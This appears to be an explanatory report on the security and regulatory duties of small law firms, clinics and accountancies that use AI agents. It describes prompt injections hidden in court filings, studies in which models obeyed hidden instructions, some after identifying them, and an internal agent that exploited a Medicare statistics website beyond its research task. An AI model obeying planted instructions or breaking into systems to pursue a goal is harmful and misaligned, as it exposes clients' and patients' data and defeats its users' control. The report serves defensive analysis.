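Sagin also describes a technical note from a court in the state of Rondônia, which recommends converting documents to plain text as a defence. This would help a person who reads the result, but it may not help a model, because models in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues obeyed hidden instructions most often in plain text. The judicial research centre CIJMG (2026) treats hidden prompts as deliberate fraud and says the most effective barrier is how judges themselves use AI tools.

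### The Connecticut case

A Connecticut plaintiff was suing New York Bariatric Group, a medical company, without a lawyer. On July 24, 2026, the plaintiff filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text for any AI to agree with the filing and work towards reversing a clerk's decision. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* reproduces the text, which appeared under the heading and at the end of the motion.

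404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed more white space in two filings than in the plaintiff's others. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., ordered the plaintiff to explain. The plaintiff said the hidden text was an audit of whether the court used AI, but hid more messages in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a video. The plaintiff told the judge these were jokes.

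On August 6, the judge took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The plaintiff must now bring paper documents to the clerk's office, but the lawsuit can continue. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction affected no ruling. Connecticut's recent court rule on AI didn't cover prompt injection, because its drafters had been thinking about unreliable AI-generated text. The judge therefore relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

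Using paper documents protects fairly well against white text, but the plaintiff pointed out to 404 Media that light grey text could survive when a clerk scans the page.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff and didn't mention the hidden text until the reporters asked whether the document contained a prompt injection. It then replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. One test can't establish how reliable a product is.

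Lawyers for the medical company would have received the same filing. The judge saw the risk to them too, writing that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output", including an expert report or a witness statement. In both Parauapebas and Connecticut, the person who hid the text had something to gain from the case, like the driver in the invented settlement-figure example. But they wanted the AI to do worse work for its user or to take their side, and neither asked for confidential information.

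Courts probably catch the clumsier attempts to hide instructions, such as a block of white text that can leave a visible gap. A single white line in a margin may leave no gap, so a law firm can't use the known cases to estimate how many hidden instructions it has already received.

### The agent that entered Medicare's statistics site

An agent can also break into a system without being hijacked. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government released to parliament.

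OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, by email that the agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public page without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* also reports that it accessed non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the same assessment but qualified it with "at this stage", as quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

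OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, after a review of billions of agent runs. Four weeks later, on September 10, it emailed Services Australia at an address where the public can report security problems. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

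Services Australia has a security centre that works day and night, but in the published timeline its work on the incident begins only after OpenAI's email. A township with one clerk would have been less likely to notice the intrusion and might not have acted on the warning. It may have no address for security reports, and the clerk might delete a stranger's unexpected email about a hacked server because phishing emails often look like that.

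The incident raises the question of who must notify whom. Vendors usually promise by contract to tell their customers about breaches, but the owner of a website that an agent enters may not be a customer. Such an owner depends on the company running the agent to discover the problem, find the right person to tell and describe the damage accurately. If residents' records might be involved, the owner must also decide whether the company's account is reliable enough to tell residents that their data are safe.

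A small office could also be in OpenAI's position. A law firm preparing an injury claim might give an agent the ordinary task of researching medical spending. A commercial product should be less likely to break into a website, because it would have the safeguards that OpenAI's internal agent lacked. But if it did, the firm might be the only one able to warn the website's owner. OpenAI could reconstruct what happened because it had kept records of its agents' work. A firm without such records might not know which sites its agent had visited.

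### Why a small office might not notice

None of these cases involved an attacker stealing client or patient data from a small office through its agent, but the EchoLeak and ShareLeak demonstrations show that such theft is technically possible.

A real theft would become public only if the office noticed it, traced it to a document and named that cause in its breach notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that offices notice half of such thefts, trace one in five of those to a document, and name the cause in one notice out of four. The public would hear about one theft in 40. Many notices from ordinary breaches gave no clear cause.

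The agent may not warn the user about a hidden instruction. Across the formats in the web study, commercial models such as GPT pointed out the instruction in only about a quarter of runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

The evidence can also disappear. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the web pages that had carried instructions in their main text and could no longer find about a third of the instructions, in some cases because the site had changed a form or taken down an advert. An emailed PDF lasts longer, but only if the office keeps the original file. A printout or the agent's summary would not contain the white text.

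Even with the original file, the office would need a log to know what the agent did after reading it. Without a log, a stolen password would often seem a more likely explanation than the agent, so the office might change its passwords and leave the agent running.

An instruction like the one in Parauapebas would be harder to spot than data theft, which may come to light when a criminal uses the data. If an AI had followed the instruction, the employer's lawyer would have received a thin draft that failed to challenge the worker's documents, and might have concluded only that the software did legal work poorly.

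## What do legal regulators require of lawyers who use agents?

Legal regulators in the United States mostly apply lawyers' existing duties to AI agents instead of writing new security rules. A lawyer must understand the agent, keep clients' information confidential and supervise the agent's work. In May 2026, California published the most detailed account of how these duties apply to agents, and Oregon and Alabama also issued advice that year. All three want lawyers to review what an agent does, but none of them mentions prompt injection. The UK's privacy regulator has fined two law firms over missing security controls, though neither case involved AI.

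### How professional duties become security duties

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, and states adopt and enforce their own versions. In July 2024, the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. Many states treat the opinion as a baseline, according to *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), a list of guidance from around the country.

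The duty of competence extends to the tools a lawyer uses. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* summarises the ABA's position that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool does, what its limits are and how its output may fail, but need not become AI engineers. For the five-person firm with the letter-reading agent, that understanding ought to include knowing that the text of a letter can redirect the agent.

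The duty of confidentiality requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent both disclosure of client information and unauthorised access to it. When lawyers used only chatbots, much of the advice concerned what they typed. Alabama still recommends removing clients' names from prompts where possible. But an agent opens the case file itself, and letters from the other side arrive with names already in them. Confidentiality then depends on which files the agent can open and where it can send what it finds.

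The duty of supervision covers nonlawyer staff and outside firms that work for the practice. With an agent, it means someone has to approve its actions and read its log.

Few bars have applied these duties to agents in any detail. The list of guidance, last updated on July 25, 2026, covers 17 jurisdictions, but only its California entry mentions agents. The list leaves out at least the 2026 texts from Oregon and Alabama.

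### California's guidance

In August 2025, California's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider guidance on lawyers' use of agents. According to Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026), a working group watched live demonstrations of agents and rewrote the bar's 2023 advice. The result is the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

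Before using an agent, a California lawyer must understand how independently it works, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach and what safeguards it has. The state bar distinguishes between standalone chatbots, chatbots connected to other software, and agents with continuing access to the firm's data. The more an agent can reach and do on its own, the more care the lawyer must take.

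The bar tells lawyers to evaluate and limit an agent's access to email, client files and calendars, and to monitor what it does. It warns that a badly configured agent could disclose one client's information in another client's case. The five-person firm therefore has a reason not to let its agent search every open case when it only needs to file today's letter.

In California, lawyers must not let an agent automatically send client information outside the firm "without appropriate safeguards and human review". This covers emails, court filings and other transfers of data. In the settlement-figure example, a lawyer sends the drafts the agent writes, which seems to comply, but opening a draft to check it could leak the figure through an image loaded from outside the firm. Because California asks for safeguards as well as review, a careful reading would require the firm to block such images,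 though only a lawyer who knew about the problem would read it that way.

The bar also says that reasonable efforts require more than relying on "generalized marketing assurances". Lawyers may need to read the vendor's terms and technical documents, or consult IT professionals or cybersecurity experts. A vendor could mislead lawyers by truthfully advertising a tiny success rate for direct attacks, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, but leaving out the much higher rate for attacks hidden in documents. A lawyer would need some knowledge of security to ask for the missing rate.

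The bar expects lawyers to choose a product carefully, and also to reassess it as the vendor changes it and before using it for new kinds of work. Lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI and train their staff. A junior lawyer must refuse an instruction to use an agent in a way that breaks the junior's own duties, so an employee can't leave it to the owner to decide whether a use is acceptable.

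The consent requirement is the hardest to apply. A lawyer must get a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into an AI tool that may present "material risks to confidentiality or security", but the bar does not define a material risk. After seeing the results of the DecodingTrust-Agent legal tests, a cautious lawyer might ask every client for consent before connecting an agent to the firm's mailbox, and would then have to explain a risk that the guidance does not mention.

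The guidance interprets duties that already bind every lawyer in the state, so much of it uses the word "must" even though it is not a new set of rules. The bar has also proposed changes to the official comments on six rules, including those on competence, confidentiality and supervision, but Mohebbi and Brewer note that the text of the rules would stay the same. Any rule changes would need the Supreme Court's approval.

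### Oregon and Alabama

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) covers a narrower use, chatbots on law firms' websites that talk to potential clients. It allows firms to use them, including ones that use agents. The bar gives the example of an agent whose goal is to turn a visitor into a client. The agent might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer, and the visitor could reasonably believe that the firm had taken the case.

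Like the housing office's web form, an intake agent is an easy target for prompt injection, especially if it can search the firm's client records. Oregon's advice would reduce that risk, although the bar was writing about other problems. The bar suggests that firms keep each client's information separate and protect it from any unauthorised person or system, including other chatbots. It also considers it prudent for a lawyer to approve an agent's independent actions.

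Oregon expects lawyers to consider the firms whose software a chatbot company uses, as well as the company itself, because it may pass information to them. Lawyers may need to hire a professional to understand the product.

The two states take different approaches to supervision. Oregon has lawyers supervise the service provider rather than treat the agent as an assistant, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*. The bar suggests checking a vendor's references, security policies and hiring practices. A five-person firm might get answers from a local software company, but it has little chance of finding out how OpenAI hires its engineers.

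Alabama treats AI as a non-lawyer assistant whose work a lawyer must check. A small firm can do more of this checking itself. The comparison with a human assistant is imperfect, because an agent might answer a request for the client's lowest settlement figure that it found in the other driver's statement, while a paralegal would show the request to the lawyer.

Alabama's guidance gives sole practitioners and large firms the same obligations, although the bar accepts that their resources and risks differ. It recommends a documented human check before any action by an agent, written limits on what the agent may do alone, and regular audits of its activity log. If "any action" includes saving a letter or adding a date to the calendar, someone in the five-person firm would have to approve dozens of small steps a day, and the firm would probably stop doing the checks or stop using the agent. California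 focuses on information leaving the firm, which is easier to follow but would not stop an agent from filing a letter in the wrong place.

Alabama advises lawyers to keep original documents instead of relying on AI summaries, and to record which tool they used, when, for what task and how they checked the result. These steps would also help after an attack, because the originals would preserve any hidden text and the record would help a reviewer find the task that went wrong.

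The three texts cover most of the work of a security function:

| Task | State Bar of California | Oregon State Bar | Alabama State Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Set policies on AI use | No specific advice | Approve tools centrally and keep records of use |
| Access settings | Limit what the agent can reach | Keep clients' information separate | Write down what the agent may do alone |
| Vendor review | Look beyond marketing | Check the vendor and its suppliers | Ask about safeguards and audit trails |
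| Updates | Reassess as the product changes | Revisit the choice periodically | Reassess periodically |
| Log monitoring | Monitor the agent | Review the chatbot's messages | Audit activity logs regularly |
| Incident response | No specific advice | Correct misstatements promptly | Correct errors that audits find |

None of this guidance explains how to shut down an agent that has leaked a client's file. Lawyers have to turn to older guidance on data breaches, such as the ABA's Formal Opinion 483 from 2018, which requires them to stop a breach and tell current clients whose information it affects.

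### Florida and New York

Florida's proposed opinion is stricter about which tasks an agent may do. Under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). The Florida Bar also wants lawyers to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program, and to warn them that their own chats with an outside AI service may not be privileged. As of December 3, 2026, a committee was due to vote on the proposal the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.

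A ban on negotiation would not have protected the settlement figure in the earlier example, because the agent was only filing post and writing drafts, the sort of clerical tasks lawyers are most likely to delegate. Florida's proposal does, however, describe a calendar agent that reviews a lawyer's email and contacts people about meetings, and it warns that each task "presents its own risks".

The New York State Bar Association's governing body approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The document has separate guidelines on supervising vendors and on AI systems authorised to act. The association is voluntary and does not discipline lawyers, but courts and disciplinary committees can consult its advice.

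A lawyer who practises in several states may have to follow several of these texts. In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework within the ABA's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

### The missing warning about prompt injection

Guidance from California, Oregon and Alabama discusses hallucinations, false statements that an AI produces, such as invented court cases. New York's glossary defines "hallucination" and "prompt" but not "prompt injection". Lawyers who read this guidance will learn to look for an agent's mistakes, but may not learn that an opponent can cause them deliberately.

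Alabama's bar comes closest, reprinting ten "commandments" for legal agents by Steven Cordero. The first is that an agent should accept prompts only from the attorney. An agent that always followed this rule would be immune to prompt injection, but no vendor can guarantee that an agent will always follow it. The bar also cautions that building such principles into an agent will not ensure that it follows them.

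General rules can still cover attacks they don't mention. California requires lawyers to understand an AI system's "common failure modes", and by late 2026 it would be hard to argue that prompt injection isn't one. A disciplinary body could cite public warnings, such as the Connecticut judge's in August, as evidence that a lawyer should have known about the risk. Limiting an agent's access also reduces the damage from an attack, even if the lawyer has never heard of it.

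The omission matters more for approval steps. Someone checking a draft for hallucinations looks for wrong names and invented cases. Unless they also know about prompt injection, they may not ask why a routine reply contains a link, or why the agent opened a second client's file to write it.

### What regulators do themselves

American bars mainly publish advice, train lawyers and discipline them after the fact. The California, Oregon and Alabama texts do not provide for inspections of firms' agents, approve particular products or set minimum technical requirements such as a login method. Mohebbi and Brewer list the effect of California's guidance on the bar's own budget and staffing as "None", so the bar is evidently not paying for inspectors under it. The California bar has emailed all its lawyers about hallucinations and held panels on AI at its 2026 ethics symposium.

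It has also publicised three disciplinary matters involving AI, all concerning invented authorities in court filings. A judge or an opponent can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. A leak through an agent may leave no sign outside the firm's own logs, so regulators will probably discipline lawyers for leaks less often.

Illinois offers more practical help, though it still leaves lawyers to vet AI tools themselves. Its lawyer disciplinary commission published a guide in late 2025 with flowcharts and checklists for doing so, according to the list of ethics guidance.

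Clients and others can also sue a firm that loses their data. According to an article quoted by Bressler, there is substantial precedent for suing lawyers who held information that was compromised. Lawsuits may encourage firms to take more care, but they too come after the damage is done.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority requires firms to keep clients' affairs confidential and to have effective systems for managing risk. It also authorises new firms. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help recover small debts, after examining how the firm would check the AI's work and protect confidentiality. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and named solicitors remain responsible. The authorisation covers the firm and does not certify its software for use by other firms. An existing firm that starts using an agent does not normally go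 through such an examination.

### The fines on Tuckers and DPP Law

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk. It has fined two law firms that handle criminal cases:

| Firm | Fine | Missing controls | What the attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuckers Solicitors (2022) | £98,000 | A second login check for remote access, prompt security updates and encryption of stored files | 60 bundles of court documents, which they published |
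| DPP Law (2025) | £60,000 | A second login check on an administrator account | More than 32 gigabytes of data, some of which appeared on the dark web |

The ICO accepted that the criminals were mainly to blame for the ransomware attack on Tuckers in August 2020, but found that the firm's poor security had given them a weakness to exploit. Tuckers had taken about five months to install an important security update. It had also failed an assessment under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, and its own policy called for a second login check where one was available. The ICO could therefore measure the firm against standards that existed before the attack.

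Attackers got into DPP Law's systems in June 2022 through a rarely used administrator account for an old case management system. The firm learned of the theft only when the National Crime Agency told it that clients' information was online. It had not thought that losing access to its data counted as a breach, and it took 43 days to report the incident, although the law normally allows 72 hours.

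An agent's account could become a similar weakness. If a firm tries an agent for a month and then forgets about it, the account may still have access to the case files with nobody monitoring it. The ICO acted after the theft in both cases, but its reasoning gives other firms a list of basic controls to check. Neither decision lists controls for agents, because neither firm was using one.

### Is "reasonable efforts" a fair standard for a small firm?

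The ABA's official comment on confidentiality tells lawyers to weigh how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is without further protection, and how expensive or difficult that protection would be. So a sole practitioner who writes wills does not need the monitoring centre of a thousand-lawyer firm. This flexibility also helps rules last, because the duties in Opinion 512 could apply to agents unchanged, whereas a technical checklist from 2024 might have covered only chatbots. California's ethics committee takes this view and sees no need for further rules until AI raises problems that the existing ones don't address.

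A small firm has to estimate the likelihood of a leak, but nobody has good figures for it. Consulting an expert costs money, and the firm's usual IT provider may know little about agents. Spending more does not guarantee security either, as the breaches at Canada's largest firms showed.

A disciplinary body judges the firm's efforts after something has gone wrong, when the missing precaution is easy to identify, so a lawyer who made a sensible guess about which precautions were needed could look careless.

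The critics are right about the difficulty of estimating risk, but that is a better reason to add a few specific minimum requirements than to abandon the general standard. A firm can turn on a second login check without knowing how likely an attack is. California's requirement of human review before client information leaves the firm works in much the same way. The owner of a five-person practice can find out whether the agent is able to send email, even with no realistic way to work out how likely a hidden line in a PDF is to take control of it.

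## What must clinics, accountancies and small public agencies do?

A US clinic that uses an AI agent must analyse the risks to patient data, sign a contract with the vendor and notify patients if their data leaks. An accountancy that prepares tax returns must put someone in charge of security, oversee its vendors and keep a written plan. No single set of rules covers small public agencies, so their duties depend on their state and the records they hold. Most of these rules predate today's agents, but they apply to any software that handles the data.

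### A clinic's risk analysis

HIPAA's Security Rule covers all patient information that a clinic creates, receives, stores or sends electronically. The clinic must carry out a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to that information. HHS expects the clinic to write down where the information is, what could go wrong, how likely and how harmful each problem would be, and what the clinic will do about it, but prescribes no method or format. HHS also has a risk assessment tool for small and medium-sized practices.

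Suppose a two-doctor clinic buys an AI scribe, an agent that listens to appointments, reads recent letters in the patient's record for background and drafts a note for the doctor to approve. According to the law firm Foley's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, the clinic must update its risk analysis to include the scribe. The new entries might cover a thief copying recordings from the vendor, a note ending up in the wrong patient's chart, and a hidden line in a referral letter that makes the agent leave a blood thinner out of its note.

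A clinic's risk analysis has to cover attacks that falsify a summary, such as one that omits a patient's blood thinner, even if no data leaves the clinic. The Security Rule protects the integrity of records as well as their confidentiality.

The clinic must also estimate how likely each problem is. For hidden instructions in its post, a rough judgement such as "unlikely but severe" is probably enough, since HHS doesn't require numbers. The clinic only has to guard against threats it can reasonably anticipate. HHS's guidance doesn't mention prompt injection, but after EchoLeak and the court cases in Brazil and Connecticut, a clinic would struggle to argue that it couldn't have anticipated the threat.

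Some of the rule's measures are "required" and others, including encryption, are "addressable". HHS says that addressable measures are not optional, though many people read the term that way. If a clinic decides that an addressable measure is unreasonable for it, the clinic must document why and adopt an equivalent if a reasonable one exists.

HHS doesn't say how often to repeat the analysis, but mentions intervals of up to three years. Three years would be too long for an agent, because one update like Anthropic's October change to Cowork could make the analysis wrong about where patient data goes. HHS recommends doing the analysis while a clinic is planning to adopt a technology, which for an agent means before anyone connects it to patient records.

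HIPAA also requires clinics to regularly review records of activity on their systems. KevinMD's *Why HIPAA settlements hit independent practices* (2026), an article by a company that evaluates vendors for doctors, says most practices have logs in their records software but few have a routine for reading them. It suggests a monthly check with a short written note of the findings. A clinic can do this for a scribe only if the vendor supplies a usable log, so it should ask to see one before buying.

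*AI Meets HIPAA Security* (Leopard and Badger, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of healthcare organisations had no approval process for AI and only 31% were actively monitoring it. The survey wasn't limited to small clinics, which probably do less.

### The contract with the scribe's vendor

A clinic that sends patient information to an AI vendor is disclosing it to another company, which HIPAA allows only after the two have signed a business associate agreement. This contract commits the vendor to protecting the data and using it only as agreed. The clinic needs the agreement even if it has a good medical reason for using the product, according to the law firm Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026).

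Small practices can easily get this wrong because the same AI model comes in several products. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft typically offer the agreement with only some of their business versions, and not with their consumer versions. A doctor might use an approved account at work, then open what looks like the same chatbot on a personal phone. Pasting a single patient history into it would be an unlawful disclosure, even if nobody misused the information.

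The agreement must require the vendor to report security incidents and any use of the data that the contract doesn't allow. It must also bind the vendor's subcontractors, so if a scribe company runs its product on another firm's model, the protections must apply to that firm too. HIPAA doesn't require a short deadline for the vendor's reports, but Holland & Hart says clinics will usually want one.

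Foley has seen vendor contracts with no valid agreement, and others that let the vendor train its models on patient data without the authorisation HIPAA requires. A clinic without a lawyer could at least check for these two problems.

Even with a signed agreement, HIPAA requires clinics to limit the data an agent sees for billing and administration to the minimum necessary for the task. Holland & Hart gives the example of pasting a whole record into a chatbot to draft one letter, which is probably too much. An agent that can open every patient's record to prepare one bill has the same problem on a larger scale. But the minimum-necessary limit does not apply to disclosures for treatment, so it does little to restrict a scribe that summarises records for a doctor. Any restriction on the scribe's access would have to come from the clinic's own risk analysis.

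Some records need the patient's specific authorisation even when the vendor has signed an agreement. These include psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps separately from the main record. A therapist who gives an agent access to a folder containing these notes without that authorisation has probably broken the rule, even if the agent never uses them. Records from addiction treatment programmes have their own federal confidentiality rules.

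### When a clinic has to notify patients

If someone sees or receives patient information in a way HIPAA doesn't allow, it is presumed to be a breach unless the clinic shows, in a written assessment, a low probability that the information was compromised. The clinic must tell affected patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. It must tell HHS within the same 60 days if the breach affects 500 or more people, and report smaller breaches to HHS once a year. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also tell the news media.

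Foley warns that it could be a breach if the scribe puts one patient's diagnosis in another's chart, even by mistake. If the clinic corrects the chart and finds that nobody outside the practice opened it, that would support a finding that there was a low probability the information had been compromised.

A hijacked agent is harder to assess. Suppose a referral letter contains hidden text, and the clinic later finds that the agent attached other patients' test results to its reply. The clinic needs the agent's log to know whose results went out. Without a log, it can't easily rebut the presumption by showing that a particular patient's data stayed safe, and it might have to notify every patient whose record the agent could open. Limiting the agent's access therefore reduces both the harm and the number of notification letters.

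The 60 days begin when staff discover the breach or, according to KevinMD, when they reasonably should have known about it. A clinic may therefore already be late if the evidence sat in a log for six months before anyone read it. One California dental practice took 22 months to report its breach to HHS.

A vendor can agree to send the notices, but the clinic remains responsible for them. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, vendors with many contractors may themselves learn of a breach late, so a contract deadline set a few days after the incident, rather than after its discovery, can be impossible to meet.

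### The stricter rule that has not arrived

In January 2025, HHS proposed the first changes to the Security Rule since 2013. The proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would end the distinction between required and addressable measures. Clinics would have to use encryption and a second login check, scan for weaknesses every six months, and have a penetration test (a simulated attack) done every year. They would also need each vendor to confirm in writing every 12 months that it has certain technical protections, according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026).

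The proposal covers AI directly. Leopard and Badger explain that a clinic would have to inventory any AI that handles patient data and assess what the AI can read and who receives its output. The inventory would help an office that hadn't realised its fax tool was an agent. A duty to fix known flaws promptly would help less, because the vendor, not the clinic, has to fix a flaw such as EchoLeak.

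None of this is in force. HHS had expected to finish the rule in May 2026, but its current schedule lists it as a long-term action with a date of July 2027. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, explains that agencies use this label when they expect to take no regulatory action within 12 months, and calls such dates "typically aspirational". Meanwhile, HHS continues to enforce the existing Security Rule. On November 19, 2026, HHS published a separate final rule changing HIPAA's Privacy Rule, as Michigan Health & Hospital Association's *HIPPA Privacy Rule Changed to Support Coordinated Care* reports.

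The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make medical records software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that HHS would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A hospital's security team could work out what that meant, but a two-doctor clinic would have to ask its IT provider and hope that HHS agreed with the answer. Cost is also a serious objection, because a yearly penetration test requires a specialist and might not cover the agent.

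### What small practices have paid

HHS publishes its settlements. These three involved small or specialised providers, and in each case the provider also accepted two years of monitoring:

| Provider | Size | What happened | Failure HHS found | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Neurology, New York (April 2025) | Five staff | Ransomware, 6,800 people | Inadequate risk analysis | $25,000 |
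| Vision Upright MRI, California (May 2025) | "Small", no staff figure | Intruder reached an unsecured image server, 21,778 people | No risk analysis ever; late notices | $5,000 |
| Top of the World Ranch, Illinois (February 2026) | No staff figure | Phishing of one mailbox, 1,980 people | Inadequate risk analysis | $103,000 |

The staff figure for the neurology practice comes from DistilINFO's *Small Practice Hit with Significant Ransomware Penalty*. The rest comes from HHS's announcements about the practice, the imaging provider and the treatment centre.

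The payments don't rise with the number of patients. The imaging provider's breach affected about eleven times as many people as the treatment centre's, but the provider paid a twentieth as much. HHS doesn't explain the difference, but it can take a provider's finances into account. According to Physicians Practice (2026), it did so for MMG Fusion, a software company that paid $10,000 after a breach affecting 15 million people. Medcurity reports a much larger penalty of $1.19 million, which HHS imposed on Gulf Coast Pain Consultants in December 2024.

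The law sets four levels of penalty. According to KevinMD, the lowest is for violations a clinic couldn't reasonably have known about, and the highest is for wilful neglect that it failed to correct within 30 days. Holland & Hart says the yearly cap ranges from $25,000 to about $2 million, depending on the level. A clinic that had found a problem with its agent and was already fixing it would therefore be in a much better position than one that had noticed and done nothing.

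Medcurity found that recent Security Rule settlements almost always cite a poor risk analysis. This doesn't show that poor analysis caused the breaches, because HHS has an initiative that selects cases to enforce this requirement. HHS (2026) announced the initiative's 14th action in June. It is also easy to prove that a risk analysis was inadequate, even years after an attack. KevinMD's article claims that late notices are the largest source of penalties for small practices, but only one of these three settlements mentions them.

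Most breached providers pay nothing to HHS. Medcurity counted 18 settlements and penalties in 2025, some of them unrelated to security, and about 419 reports of large breaches in the first half of that year. The pace has slowed since, according to *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026). Cases also take years. The neurology practice reported its attack in December 2020 and settled more than four years later, and a large Pennsylvania hospital network attacked in February 2023 settled in October 2026 (Fisher, 2026, *Ransomware Fallout*). If investigations keep taking this long, the first settlement involving an agent that a clinic connected in 2026 may not come until around 2030.

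### NHS England's scheme for AI scribes

HHS doesn't certify AI scribes or keep a list of acceptable ones, so each American clinic has to vet its own. NHS England, by contrast, published guidance in April 2025 that sets out the clinical safety, data protection and security standards a scribe must meet. A scribe that generates summaries is also likely to need registration as a medical device. NHS England later opened a national registry of scribe suppliers.

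Suppliers certify themselves for the registry, so a listing does not mean that NHS England has tested the product. A family doctor's practice must still do its own clinical safety and data protection assessments, but it can start from a list of companies that have made specific, checkable statements. A similar practice in Ohio has no such list and starts with a supplier's sales call. Neither country requires products to be tested with hidden instructions in a referral letter.

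### The Safeguards Rule for accountancies

Accountants sometimes fall under HIPAA too. BST & Co., a New York accounting firm, held a medical client's patient data when ransomware hit the firm in 2019. It paid $175,000 over an inadequate risk analysis, according to HHS (2025). An accountancy whose agent reads a clinic's billing records should check whether it has signed its own business associate agreement.

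For most small accountancies, the main rule is the Safeguards Rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The rule applies to financial institutions, which include firms that prepare personal tax returns. It may not cover a bookkeeper who works only for companies.

The firm must choose a "qualified individual" to run its security. The rule requires no particular degree or certificate, so in a five-person firm this will often be the owner. The firm can give the job to someone at its managed service provider, but it stays responsible and must have a senior person supervise them. The qualified individual should also be the one who asks about a new agent, a responsibility that surveys suggest many small firms have never assigned.

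The Safeguards Rule names more technical controls than the current HIPAA rule. A firm must encrypt client information, limit each user's access to what they need, monitor what users do, and require multi-factor authentication for anyone who logs in to a system. The qualified individual can approve an equivalent control in writing. The authentication requirement applies to people, but an agent usually connects with a stored credential that bypasses it, so a firm can follow the rule and still leave that credential unprotected.

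The firm must choose vendors that can protect client data, require that protection by contract, and reassess the vendors periodically. For an agent that reads invoices and updates payment records, a sensible reassessment would include checking whether the product has gained new abilities since the firm signed the contract and whether anyone has published an attack on it.

Firms holding information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the requirements for a written risk assessment, continuous monitoring or regular penetration testing, a written incident response plan, and an annual report to the firm's leadership. They still need a qualified individual, encryption, the second login check and vendor oversight. The threshold covers everyone whose information the firm holds, not just this year's clients, so a practice that files 1,000 joint returns a year and never deletes old ones could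 exceed the threshold without growing.

The exemption saves a small firm much of the paperwork, but it also drops the requirements for a written risk assessment and a response plan, both of which would help with an agent. Writing the assessment might lead an owner to notice that the agent can both read strangers' invoices and change bank details. Without a response plan, the firm has to work out how to disconnect the agent while it may still be leaking files.

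If someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without permission, the firm must tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Encrypted storage would help little if an attacker hijacked the agent, because the agent opens files in readable form and would send them out unencrypted. State laws determine when the firm must tell its clients.

The FTC generally can't fine a firm for a first violation of the Safeguards Rule, but it can obtain an order requiring better security and seek fines if the firm breaks it. After attackers got into nearly 9,000 accounts at TaxSlayer, a tax software company, the company agreed in a 2017 FTC settlement to outside security assessments every two years for a decade. For a five-person accountancy, ten years of these assessments might cost more than the neurology practice's $25,000.

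### Tax plans and clients' consent

The Safeguards Rule requires every covered firm, including the exempt ones, to have a written security programme. The IRS, the US tax agency, calls this a written information security plan. Its Publication 4557 explains how tax preparers should protect taxpayers' data. Publication 5708 is a template that a small practice can fill in, with places for the person in charge, an inventory of equipment, rules for staff and steps to take after a breach. When paid preparers renew their IRS registration, they must confirm that they know they are required to have a plan.

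The template is probably the most practical document any of these regulators offers a small office. But its 2024 edition predates products like Cowork, and an office filling in an inventory of laptops and printers may not think to list a mailbox connector. A firm can add the agent, its account and its connectors to the inventory as extra lines.

Section 7216 of the tax code separately makes it a crime for a tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose tax return information, or use it for anything except preparing the return, without consent or a legal exception. The crime is punishable by up to a year in prison. A related civil penalty of $250 per disclosure, usually capped at $10,000 a year, doesn't require recklessness.

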